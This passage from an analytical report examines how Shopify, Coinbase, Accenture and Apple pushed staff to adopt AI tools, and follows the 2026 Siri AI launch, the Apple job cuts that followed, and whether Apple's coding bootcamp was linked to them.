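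The hiring rule attracted the most attention. Before asking for more people or resources, teams "must demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI", as quoted by Fortune (2025). Fortune paraphrased this as having to prove that AI can't do the work, which is a harsher demand. A team can explain why the tools it tried fell short, but it can't prove that no AI tool could do the job. For example, a support team that wants two more people could give its manager evidence by running an AI tool on 200 of last month's customer questions and reporting how many answers were wrong. It could also write a page of plausible reasons without trying anything. Under the quoted wording, the manager decides whether those reasons are enough.

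Lütke offered little formal teaching. "Learning is self-directed, but share what you learned," he wrote, and he pointed staff to internal channels where colleagues posted their prompts. The six demands set no deadline and no minimum amount of use, so whether asking AI one question a day met the baseline would depend on who wrote the engineer's review.

A memo shows what a chief executive wanted but not what employees did. To judge the hiring rule, an outsider would need to know how many hiring requests managers refused, and whether those teams got the work done with AI or just did less. Shopify's total headcount would be a poor substitute for this information, because companies slow hiring for many reasons.

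### Coinbase

Brian Armstrong, who runs Coinbase, the largest cryptocurrency exchange based in the US, had bought licences for GitHub Copilot and Cursor and heard that getting the company's engineers started on them might take several quarters. He "went rogue", as he put it, and posted a Slack message telling every engineer to get set up by the end of the week. Anyone who hadn't would have to attend a meeting with him on Saturday, according to Fortune (2025).

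Armstrong told this story in August 2025 in *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong on bitcoin going to $1 million*, an episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint hosted by John Collison, cofounder of the payments company Stripe. Some engineers at the Saturday meeting had a good reason, such as having just returned from a trip. "Some of them didn't, and they got fired," he said. Fortune (2026) quoted the remark again the following May.

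Armstrong fired people for not meeting a fairly small demand. Engineers had to get started with the tools, but he told them they didn't have to use them daily until the company had done some training. Most could probably have complied within an hour. Tech.co's *Coinbase CEO Fires AI-Averse Engineers After Just One Week* describes the people he fired as having refused AI. Some may have, but Armstrong's account also fits people who were busy, or who saw the message and didn't take it seriously. Tech.co also reports that Coinbase was investing in training and held monthly meetings about AI.

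The evidence for the dismissals is Armstrong's account. He was in a position to know, and few executives would invent a story about firing people over a missed deadline. But "some of them" could mean two people or fifty, and he told the story on a podcast, where a dramatic version appeals more than a careful one.

Coinbase also wanted AI to generate 50% of its new code by the end of September, up from 33% that August, according to Shibu (2025) in *Coinbase’s CEO Fired Software Engineers Who Didn’t Adopt AI Tools*. These figures show that engineers were using the tools, but not whether Coinbase was getting better software or getting it sooner.

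In May 2026 Coinbase laid off 14% of its employees. Armstrong argued that fewer layers of management would make the company more efficient, and said that over the past year he had seen engineers use AI to ship in days work that used to take much longer. He may be right about the speed, but the tools improved a great deal in that year, and engineers at companies that issued no ultimatum had access to the same ones. We therefore can't tell from his account how much the ultimatum contributed. The layoffs also meant that learning the tools didn't guarantee anyone a job, though they may also have had other causes, since an exchange's income rises and falls with cryptocurrency trading.

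### Accenture

Accenture, a consulting firm, advises other companies on adopting AI. In September 2025, its chief executive, Julie Sweet, described the firm's plans for its own staff on an earnings call (*Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2025 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript*, 2025). She said retraining was the "primary strategy", but the firm was also "exiting on a compressed timeline" people for whom, in its experience, retraining was "not a viable path" to the skills it needed. She said more than 550,000 of its 779,000 employees had already learned the fundamentals of generative AI.

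Accenture's workforce had shrunk by more than 11,000 in three months, according to The Irish Times' *Accenture to ‘exit’ staff who cannot be retrained for age of AI* (2025). This net change also reflects resignations and hiring, so it doesn't show how many people Accenture had judged it could not retrain. Angie Park, the chief financial officer, told analysts that the $865 million restructuring cost covered both severance and the disposal of two businesses that Accenture had bought. She also expected total headcount to grow over the following year, and it did, reaching about 799,000 by October 2026. Accenture was therefore replacing staff more than reducing their number.

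In February 2026, Accenture increased the pressure on staff who had stayed. Senior managers and associate directors would have to show "regular adoption" of AI to be promoted to leadership roles, and the firm began recording some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools. Use of the tools would be a "visible input" to that summer's promotion decisions, according to an internal email described in The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026). The rule exempted staff in 12 European countries, in the division that handles US federal contracts, and in some joint ventures.

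Sweet defended the rule that April in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), published as *Accenture’s Julie Sweet blew up 50 years of company history*. She said that when clients moved to digital technology in the 2010s, Accenture provided tools and training for a couple of years before it changed how it evaluated people, and that it was now following the same order in quarters instead of years. Lichtenberg wrote that Sweet had tied every employee's promotion to AI skills, a broader rule than the one in the February email.

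Accenture offered training on a large scale. It launched a certificate course open to all staff in late 2025. By the end of the year 300,000 people had completed it, and by April more than 500,000 had. Sweet put total spending on staff development at about $1 billion a year, or roughly $1,270 for each of the 786,000 people Accenture then employed. That covers all training, not just AI, so most of them can't have received weeks of instruction. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would receive more specific training in using Claude.

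### From more AI use to less

Within months, Accenture was trying to stop some of the use it had encouraged. In leaked audio obtained by 404 Media, the firm discussed how to keep non-technical staff from using tokens on trivial jobs such as turning PDFs into presentation slides. Leaked meeting notes suggest that Accenture still planned to give engineers plenty of tokens, according to ITPro.

On 1 October 2026 Accenture cut what it pays centrally for Claude to $29 per person a month. Cox (2026) explained in *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* that employees can spend more if a project or team agrees to pay, although headlines called the $29 a cap. Staff on a Premium plan get $250 of tokens a week, or about $1,080 a month, which is 37 times as much, but many are on the General plan. One employee, who used Claude Code to build a product for several clients and usually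 spent $500 to $1,000 a month, called the change disappointing. Another wanted a Premium account, but the upgrade appeared to be blocked. Accenture had removed a third person's access entirely. It also warned staff that finding a project to pay did not guarantee continued access.

The policy makes some sense given what Accenture earns. Accenture had revenue of $74.2 billion in the year to August 2026 (Fairfield, 2026, *Accenture CEO*) and about 799,000 employees (Stan, 2026, *Accenture caps staff Claude spending at $29 a month*). That is about $92,900 per employee, or $50 an hour over a 230-day year of eight-hour days. If someone on the General plan uses $1,000 of tokens a month, their project has to pay $971. At $50 an hour, the tokens must save more than 19 hours a month to cover that. A programmer building AI products for clients probably brings in far more than the average and might easily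 save that much. Someone making slides is unlikely to, and a project manager can judge who needs the tokens better than head office can.

The new charge could still discourage the people Accenture most wanted to adopt AI. Based on Anthropic's estimate of typical Claude Code spending, $29 covers less than a third of a developer's use. An engineer who has just finished a course on Claude now has to ask a project manager to pay for practice. Sweet had warned Lichtenberg that people get confused and lose trust when their incentives don't match what their leaders tell them.

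On the day the charge took effect, Sweet told investors that productivity gains from AI had raised revenue per employee. The published figures show a rise from about $89,500 to $92,900, or 3.8%. But Accenture had predicted a year earlier that exchange rates alone would add about 2% to its revenue in dollars. The rest could come from AI, higher prices, or a different mix of work. The figures did not yet clearly show that AI had made most of the workforce much more productive.

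### Why an employer might insist

The best argument for requiring staff to use AI is that voluntary adoption misses people whose habits affect everyone else. Three executives at the Big Four accounting and consulting firms told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that senior managers and partners were harder to persuade than junior staff. A partner decides how a team works and approves its results. If the partner has never used the tools, juniors may hide their use of them, or the partner may approve work without knowing which mistakes to look for. Sweet gave Lichtenberg a similar example from a client whose lawyers and compliance staff were holding up AI projects. When she asked how much AI training those employees had received, the client's head of IT didn't know of any.

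Uptake of Accenture's AI training was uneven even though the company promoted it heavily. Sweet recalled that thousands of people took the firm's generative AI training on the first night without a single email, though 5,000 people would be only 0.6% of the workforce. About 38% of staff had completed the certificate course by the end of 2025, and about 64% by April 2026. Over a third had still not completed it, although Sweet said they had known for some time that AI skills would count towards promotion.

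A deadline can help when people are simply putting a task off. Armstrong's colleagues expected sign-up to take months, but he gives no indication that the engineers needed that long to install a program. They probably had other work that seemed more urgent. When every engineer gets the tools in the same week, they can also help one another, and the company can stop planning around those who haven't started.

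METR's 2025 trial suggests that experienced developers often can't tell reliably whether AI helps them, which weakens the case for leaving the choice to employees. It also weakens the case for mandates, because the executives who issue them are even further from the work and rely largely on what their staff tell them.

Making people try a tool is easier to justify than making them keep using it. A trial takes little time and gives a reluctant engineer some basis for an opinion. Armstrong's first deadline was close to a compulsory trial, although the penalty was out of proportion. A rule that counts weekly log-ins also binds people who have tried the tools and found that they don't help. Two people familiar with the change at Accenture criticised the tools, calling some of them "broken slop generators". One, who wasn't directly affected by the rule, threatened to quit if it ever applied to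 them. Two complaints are weak evidence about tools built for a workforce of nearly 800,000, but they do point to a flaw in the rule. A manager can meet the requirement by logging in every week to a useless tool, but not by reporting that it's useless and stopping.

### When use becomes the target

A measure often stops being informative once people have a reason to raise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Counts of AI use are especially prone to this because they are so easy to increase. A senior manager at Accenture who logs in and asks for a summary of one email would leave the same record as someone who spends an hour redesigning a client's billing system with the tool.

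Coinbase measured the share of new code that AI generated, which is harder to fake but can still rise without any benefit. Suppose engineers write 67 lines by hand for every 33 that AI generates. They can reach the 50% target by having AI write 17 of their 67 lines, or by still writing all 67 and having AI generate another 67. In the second case, the codebase grows 34% faster but may do nothing new. The risk is plausible because METR's developers also wrote more code with AI without finishing sooner. The target also gives engineers a reason to use AI for delicate changes that would be quicker by hand.

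Amazon and Meta reportedly removed leaderboards meant to encourage AI use, in an effort to end tokenmaxxing, according to ITPro. Uber urged employees to use AI as much as possible, then capped spending on coding tools. Fortune (2026) also named KPMG and Ring among companies that link employees' AI use to their prospects and pay.

This evidence does not prove that staff at Shopify, Coinbase or Accenture faked their use of AI. The Accenture employees who turned PDFs into slides may have found it useful, and their token bills show only that heavy use can cost the firm more than it is worth. The log-in rule applied to senior staff, not to non-technical workers in general. To judge the rule's value, Accenture could compare the work of senior managers who came under it with that of similar managers in the 12 exempt countries, before and after February 2026. Differences between countries would complicate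 the comparison, but it would be more informative than a count of log-ins.

Shopify's hiring rule avoids some of these problems because it applies to a specific piece of work. A team can't get another employee just by running up a large token bill. But it can still exaggerate how hard it tried to use AI, and a manager under pressure to save money can accept weak evidence that AI is good enough for the job. Peer reviews have a different weakness, which is that colleagues can judge the quality of someone's work more easily than how much AI went into it, so people may make a show of using AI in meetings and shared channels.

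Forrester's *What You Can Learn From Shopify's CEO's Memo On Workforce AI* accepts Lütke's emphasis on sharing but rejects "reflexive" use and advises employees to be judicious. That is better advice for people who already know the tools. Beginners may need to overuse them for a while to find out where they fail, which is presumably what Lütke wanted. A company could ask for reflexive use for a month and judgement afterwards, but making AI use a permanent part of performance reviews makes it hard for staff to know when to switch.

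### Where Apple's course fits

Apple's plan, as The Information reported it, put more weight on time to learn than any of these policies did, and less on consequences.

| Company | What staff had to do | Time allowed | Teaching | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify | Use AI routinely, and consider it before asking for more staff | No date among the six demands | Self-directed, with shared prompts | AI use counted in reviews; teams had to justify requests for staff |
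| Coinbase | Get started with AI coding tools | Until the end of the week | Training, mostly after sign-up | Dismissal for those without a good reason |
| Accenture, senior staff | Use the firm's AI tools regularly | Until the summer 2026 promotions | A course open to all staff | No promotion to leadership |
| Apple, part of the Siri team | Attend a course in coding with AI | Several weeks | The course itself | None announced |

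Assuming an Apple engineer costs $300,000 a year, three weeks away from normal work would cost about $19,600, roughly 15 times what Accenture spends per employee on all training and development in a year. For 200 people, the total would be $3.9 million. Apple can easily afford that, and the lost weeks before a release probably mattered more than the money.

A paid course also removes the most reasonable excuse for not learning, lack of time. Coinbase's engineers had to fit the tools in around a normal week, and Shopify's had to organise their own lessons. Siri's programmers would have had colleagues beside them learning the same thing, which matters if Forrester is right that learning from colleagues counts for twice as much as formal teaching. That ratio is hard to interpret, but a group course can provide both kinds of learning.

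Engineers may still have felt pressure even though Apple announced no penalty, since some managers will remember who came back and carried on as before. But the only claim that Apple penalised low use of AI comes from an anonymous post about a different part of the company. Accenture introduced training first and promotion rules later, which shows that a gentle start can lead to a firmer policy.

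Siri's programmers had no score to raise, so they had little reason to fake their use of AI. But they could complete several weeks of lessons and then return to their old habits, which a list of people who finished the course would not show. Accenture reported that more than 550,000 employees had training in generative AI, yet five months later it still found it necessary to count how often its senior managers logged in.

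## What happened to Siri and its team after the bootcamp report

Apple presented Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, on 8 June 2026, 54 days after The Information reported on the bootcamp, and released it to the public on 14 September. In between, Apple cut about 100 jobs from its Siri and software teams and changed its chief executive.

### What Apple showed in June

The presentation covered all three abilities that Apple had promised in 2024 but not shipped. The table compares examples from Apple's two announcements.

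| Ability | Example from 2024 | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal context | Finding out when the user's mother's flight lands | Finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email |
| Awareness of the screen | Adding a texted address to a friend's contact card | Suggesting what to bring to a potluck after a friend texts about it |
| Actions in apps | Finding Saturday's barbecue photos and sending them to a friend | Editing and sharing a set of photos |

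The newer examples look slightly easier. A hotel confirmation number is in a single email, whereas the question about the flight takes several steps to answer. But a press release covers only a few uses, so the omission of the flight question is at most a hint that Siri AI still had trouble with it. One old example did return in June, when Apple showed Siri finding and playing a podcast that someone had recommended in a message, according to Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026).

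Siri AI also has features that Apple did not originally promise. It answers questions from the web, keeps past conversations in a separate app, interprets images from the phone's camera, and drafts emails in the tone the user normally takes with each recipient. These additions make it much more like a chatbot, and *Apple debuts Siri AI as a more personal assistant built on Gemini* (Dotson, 2026) called it Apple's answer to the assistants from OpenAI and Google.

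Apple wrote that it had rebuilt Siri "from the ground up". That is a stronger claim than Federighi made in 2025, when he said version one already made up about half of version two. The new design has a "system orchestrator", which can search the Spotlight index (a catalogue of what is on the device) and use what Apple calls the App Toolbox. Both work entirely on the device. For the hotel question, the orchestrator would presumably search the index for the email and pass it to a language model, which would pick out the number. The model may run on the device or on Apple's servers. Apple didn't say in the announcement whether the orchestrator also handles timers and alarms. If it does, Apple has removed the handoffs between old and new code that caused so much trouble in the 2024 design.

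It also doesn't mention Google. Apple credited its own Foundation Models, although the January agreement had based them on Gemini. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) instead says that Apple used Gemini models to train the ones behind Siri AI. Both descriptions could be right, since Apple could have trained a Gemini model further or trained smaller models to imitate Gemini's answers.

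Axios mainly criticized Apple for delivering a two-year-old idea while its rivals had moved on to agents, which carry out long jobs by themselves. Federighi told reporters that it was "very early days" for such agents. Ray Wang, an analyst at Constellation Research, thought Apple had probably done the right thing for consumers by putting privacy and trust first, even if it took longer, but he did not think software developers would be as patient.

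### Release and reception

Many iPhone owners could not use Siri AI when it came out. It requires an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 16 or a newer model. The more expressive voices and better dictation require an iPhone Air or 17 Pro. Apple also did not release it in China, where it still had to meet regulatory requirements, or on iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches in the European Union. Users in the EU could use it on a Mac or a Vision Pro.

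In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that makes the largest technology platforms open up to competitors. It wrote that regulators had rejected every solution it had proposed over several months for supporting other companies' assistants safely. This is only Apple's side of the dispute, and the company has an interest in making the law look unreasonable. Faster programming would have done little to resolve the dispute, whoever was right.

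Siri AI can draw on information in other companies' apps only if the developers connect those apps to Spotlight, and some don't want to give it access. In November the messaging app Signal began blocking iPhone screenshots by default to keep Siri AI out of its users' chats, according to iClarified.

Most reviewers liked the new Siri. At the end of June, Wirth (2026) judged in *We Tried The New Siri Beta* that Siri was finally catching up with what Apple had promised in 2024. After a month with the test version, Viticci (2026) called it "a much better Siri" in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, and thought it would probably be a massive success and that its chatbot abilities would seriously threaten OpenAI. Christoffel (2026) was just as pleased in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*. Smith (2026) was less enthusiastic in *iOS 27 preview*, calling it "practical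 but plain".

Viticci and Christoffel both write for sites devoted to Apple, whose readers and writers tend to want its products to succeed. But both had good reason to be sceptical after two years of delays, and Engadget, a general technology site, also found in early testing that the assistant could answer complex questions. These reviews are decent evidence that Siri AI was much better than the old Siri, but poor evidence of how often it fails, which was the problem in 2025.

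The nearest thing to a measurement was technology writer David Pogue's test of 125 requests, which Christoffel (2026) reported in release week in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*. The headline implies that most of the requests worked, but it doesn't give a success rate. Even if exactly 100 of the 125 had worked, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 87%, which overlaps the range of two-thirds to 80% that Apple had found unacceptable a year and a half earlier. The result also depends on which requests Pogue chose, since a list with many timers and weather questions would produce a higher rate than one full of questions about flights.

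### The August job cuts

By 22 August, Bloomberg had reported that Apple was cutting more than 200 jobs (republished by ThePrint as *Apple cuts 200 jobs across Siri, Vision Pro teams*, 2026). About 100 of the jobs were in the Vision Pro organization, where Apple largely shut down a team working on games and shrank the one producing immersive video. About 100 more were in the Siri and software teams, including some in Intelligent Systems Experience, a team responsible for some of the AI features on Apple's devices.

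In a vague statement, Apple said it was realigning some teams, would create new roles and would affect "a limited number of existing roles", and that people who lost their jobs could apply for others at the company. Bloomberg gave a more specific explanation, that Siri's new architecture requires different expertise. It didn't quote Apple, so this may have come from the company, from people who had heard it from managers, or from both. The explanation is believable, because an engineer who spent ten years maintaining the rules that match phrases to commands has less to do once a language model interprets the phrases.

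The phrase "Siri and software teams" probably covers more than Siri, though many people read it as meaning Siri alone. In *Apple Vision Pro and Software Layoffs* (2026), a blog's collection of reactions, Chris Hanson points out that "software" here is Apple's name for its whole software engineering organization. Keith Stattenfield, whom other developers described as a legend of the Mac, lost his job there after 37 years. Marko Crnković was dismissed right after WWDC, where Apple had announced several projects that Crnković had led.

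A commenter on the same page had spoken to a laid-off engineer, who said that about 80 of the people laid off were in neither the Siri nor the Vision Pro group. If that is right, and the Siri and software cuts came to about 100, only about 20 were on Siri. The claim is anonymous and second-hand, so the figure could easily be wrong, but it fits Bloomberg's description of the Siri cuts as "a small number of existing roles", which would be an odd way to describe 100 people on a team of a few hundred.

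The cuts affected 200 people, only about 0.12% of Apple's staff. Apple had 166,000 full-time employees in September 2025, according to *Apple lays off staffers ahead of CEO change* (Oreskovic, 2026). Oreskovic thought Apple seemed to have timed the cuts to get some unpleasant work done before the new chief executive arrived.

### Ternus takes over

John Ternus, who had run Apple's hardware engineering, succeeded Tim Cook as CEO on 1 September. By the end of the month he was removing layers of middle management, holding headcount flat and reducing some budget increases planned for 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Apple’s new CEO cuts managers and budgets, Bloomberg reports* (Constantin, 2026). In the second half of September Apple dismissed programme managers in hardware engineering, including about half a dozen directors, and gave them some weeks to find other jobs inside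 the company.

Ternus also wants Apple to depend less on its fixed spring and autumn launches. This could matter more to Siri's programmers than the loss of a few managers. Under a yearly schedule, finishing a feature in November instead of January may gain nothing, because users get it the following September either way. Faster programming is worth more if Apple releases features when they are ready.

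Over the summer Apple had also drawn up a plan to lay off about 5,000 people in customer support and replace them with AI agents, but it put the plan on hold. Nobody has reported a similar plan for the Siri team.

Mike Rockwell still ran Siri's engineering in early November, but might not stay. In April, a Bloomberg report quoted by 9to5Mac said he had considered leaving or becoming an adviser, had reservations about reporting to Federighi, and wanted a larger role. On 8 November, Levytam (2026) wrote in *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans* that Rockwell was still considering his future. Ternus had pressed Federighi in a private meeting for a more ambitious AI roadmap. Federighi still oversaw both Rockwell and Amar Subramanya, who leads the work on Apple's models.

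### Whether there was a second round of Siri layoffs

On 22 November, Mark Gurman reported that recent Siri layoffs had affected people who worked on older infrastructure, not on the newer AI systems. He also reported that employees had not yet noticed a major difference in how Apple operates. In September, one person had told Bloomberg that everything was "a lot more hands-on" and hectic. The accounts may differ because they come from people in different parts of the company.

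"Recent" more likely refers to the August cuts than to a later round. Engadget's *Apple reportedly cut more than 200 jobs across Vision Pro and Siri* had already described the August cuts in nearly the same terms, as aimed at teams working on the old Siri. When Bloomberg reported in early November that some employees feared layoffs, it cited the 200 job cuts in August as background.

There is some evidence of a later round of layoffs. Constantin's summary of 29 September mentions "small cuts" in the Siri, Vision Pro, AI software and Fitness+ teams. Fitness+, Apple's exercise video service, was not among the teams named in August, so Apple must have made at least a few cuts that the first reports missed or that came later. AppleInsider's *Small layoffs and budget cuts are hitting Apple, with more expected* (2026) reported that Ternus was planning more small layoffs in large teams. But no report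 gives a date or headcount for a second round at Siri, which was probably small if it happened.

### Whether the course helped the launch

No published account appears to connect anyone who attended the bootcamp with the launch of Siri AI. The closest is a remark by Federighi in June, reported by Axios, that Apple's developers were using agentic coding tools. He was talking about the company in general, and other Apple teams had been heavy users well before April.

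The September launch does not show that Apple's spring course for Siri programmers sped up the work, because September was a likely date before anyone outside Apple had heard of the course. MacRumors' *Apple Still Preparing Two New Versions of Siri as Some Employees Leave* (2026) gave March or April as the expected release for the more personal Siri, as part of iOS 26.4, with further improvements in iOS 27. A February report gave two dates for the delayed features, May and September. Apple launched in September, which kept its public promise of 2026 but missed the earlier plan by about five months.

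Meeting the September date would be weak evidence that the course helped, even if the date had been in doubt. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the course helped, and that Apple had an 85% chance of making the date if it did and an 80% chance if it didn't. Learning that Apple made the date should raise their confidence that the course helped to about 51.5%, because the launch was likely either way. These percentages are invented, but any two chances of making the date that are close together would give a similar result.

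Too much else had also changed. Siri had new managers, a new architecture and a stronger model from Google. Fortune's *Apple will use Google Gemini to power Siri* (2026) observed that the Google deal gave Apple time to get its AI in order. Coding agents also kept improving, which helped engineers whether or not they had taken a course. In the same month as the bootcamp report, 9to5Mac's *John Ternus is already overhauling Apple operations using AI, per report* described how Ternus, then the incoming chief executive, had just reorganized hardware engineering around a new AI platform. The reorganization probably did little for Siri directly, but it shows that the course was one of several AI projects at Apple at the time.

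To separate the course's effect from that of these other changes, Apple would need to compare people who took it with similar people who didn't. Suppose attendees went from four finished code changes a week in March to six in July, a rise of 50%, while colleagues who stayed at work went from five to seven, a rise of 40%, because everyone had better tools by then. The course would account for a rise of only about 7% (1.5 ÷ 1.4 = 1.07). Even that figure would be doubtful, because the people who stayed were busy with the release and may have spent July fixing bugs instead of adding features.

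Apple could have tested the course more fairly, with little extra effort, by holding it in two sessions, drawing lots for who went first, and comparing the two groups in the weeks between. Nobody has reported that it did this.

The launch is better evidence of how much the course disrupted Apple's work than of what the course achieved. Losing up to 200 programmers for several weeks in spring could have ruined the June presentation. If the course went ahead as planned, then either most of those programmers weren't essential to the presentation or others covered for them. The successful presentation is evidence against the idea that Apple recklessly sent away people it couldn't spare, although it could also have gone just as well because Apple postponed the course.

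### Whether attendees were marked for dismissal

Nobody has reported whether the people who lost their jobs in August had taken the course, and Bloomberg's article on the cuts didn't mention the bootcamp. The suspicion of a link is based on two numbers, fewer than 200 people on the course and about 100 jobs cut four months later, and on both involving Siri.

If the anonymous engineer was roughly right, only about 20 of the 100 people dismissed were on the Siri team. Apple could then have dismissed at most about a fifth of the bootcamp's attendees if 100 people attended, or a tenth if close to 200 did. A course designed to set people aside would have been a very inefficient way to dismiss so few.

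Some overlap between the dismissed Siri engineers and the bootcamp attendees would also be expected by chance. The largest course that The Information's figures allow would have had 200 people attending and 120 staying at work. If Apple had picked 20 of those 320 people at random, typically 12 or 13 of them would have taken the course. Finding that most of the dismissed engineers had attended would therefore be almost no evidence of a link. Chance alone would produce 17 or more attendees among the 20 less than 3% of the time, so a number that high would need another explanation.

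An obvious explanation for the overlap between the course and the layoffs involves no secret list. Engineers who maintained the old command system may have been the least familiar with AI coding agents, so Apple may have sent them to the course first. Their work also disappeared when Siri AI replaced that system. The change of architecture would then have led Apple to train these engineers in April and lay them off in August, even if the managers who planned the course did not know that cuts were coming.

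The course might equally have saved some jobs. Apple said it was creating new roles around the updated Siri, and engineers from the old system would have been better candidates for them after several weeks of learning current tools. If so, attendees would have been less likely to leave than their colleagues. Confirming this would require comparing the list of attendees with the list of people who left, and Apple is unlikely to publish either.
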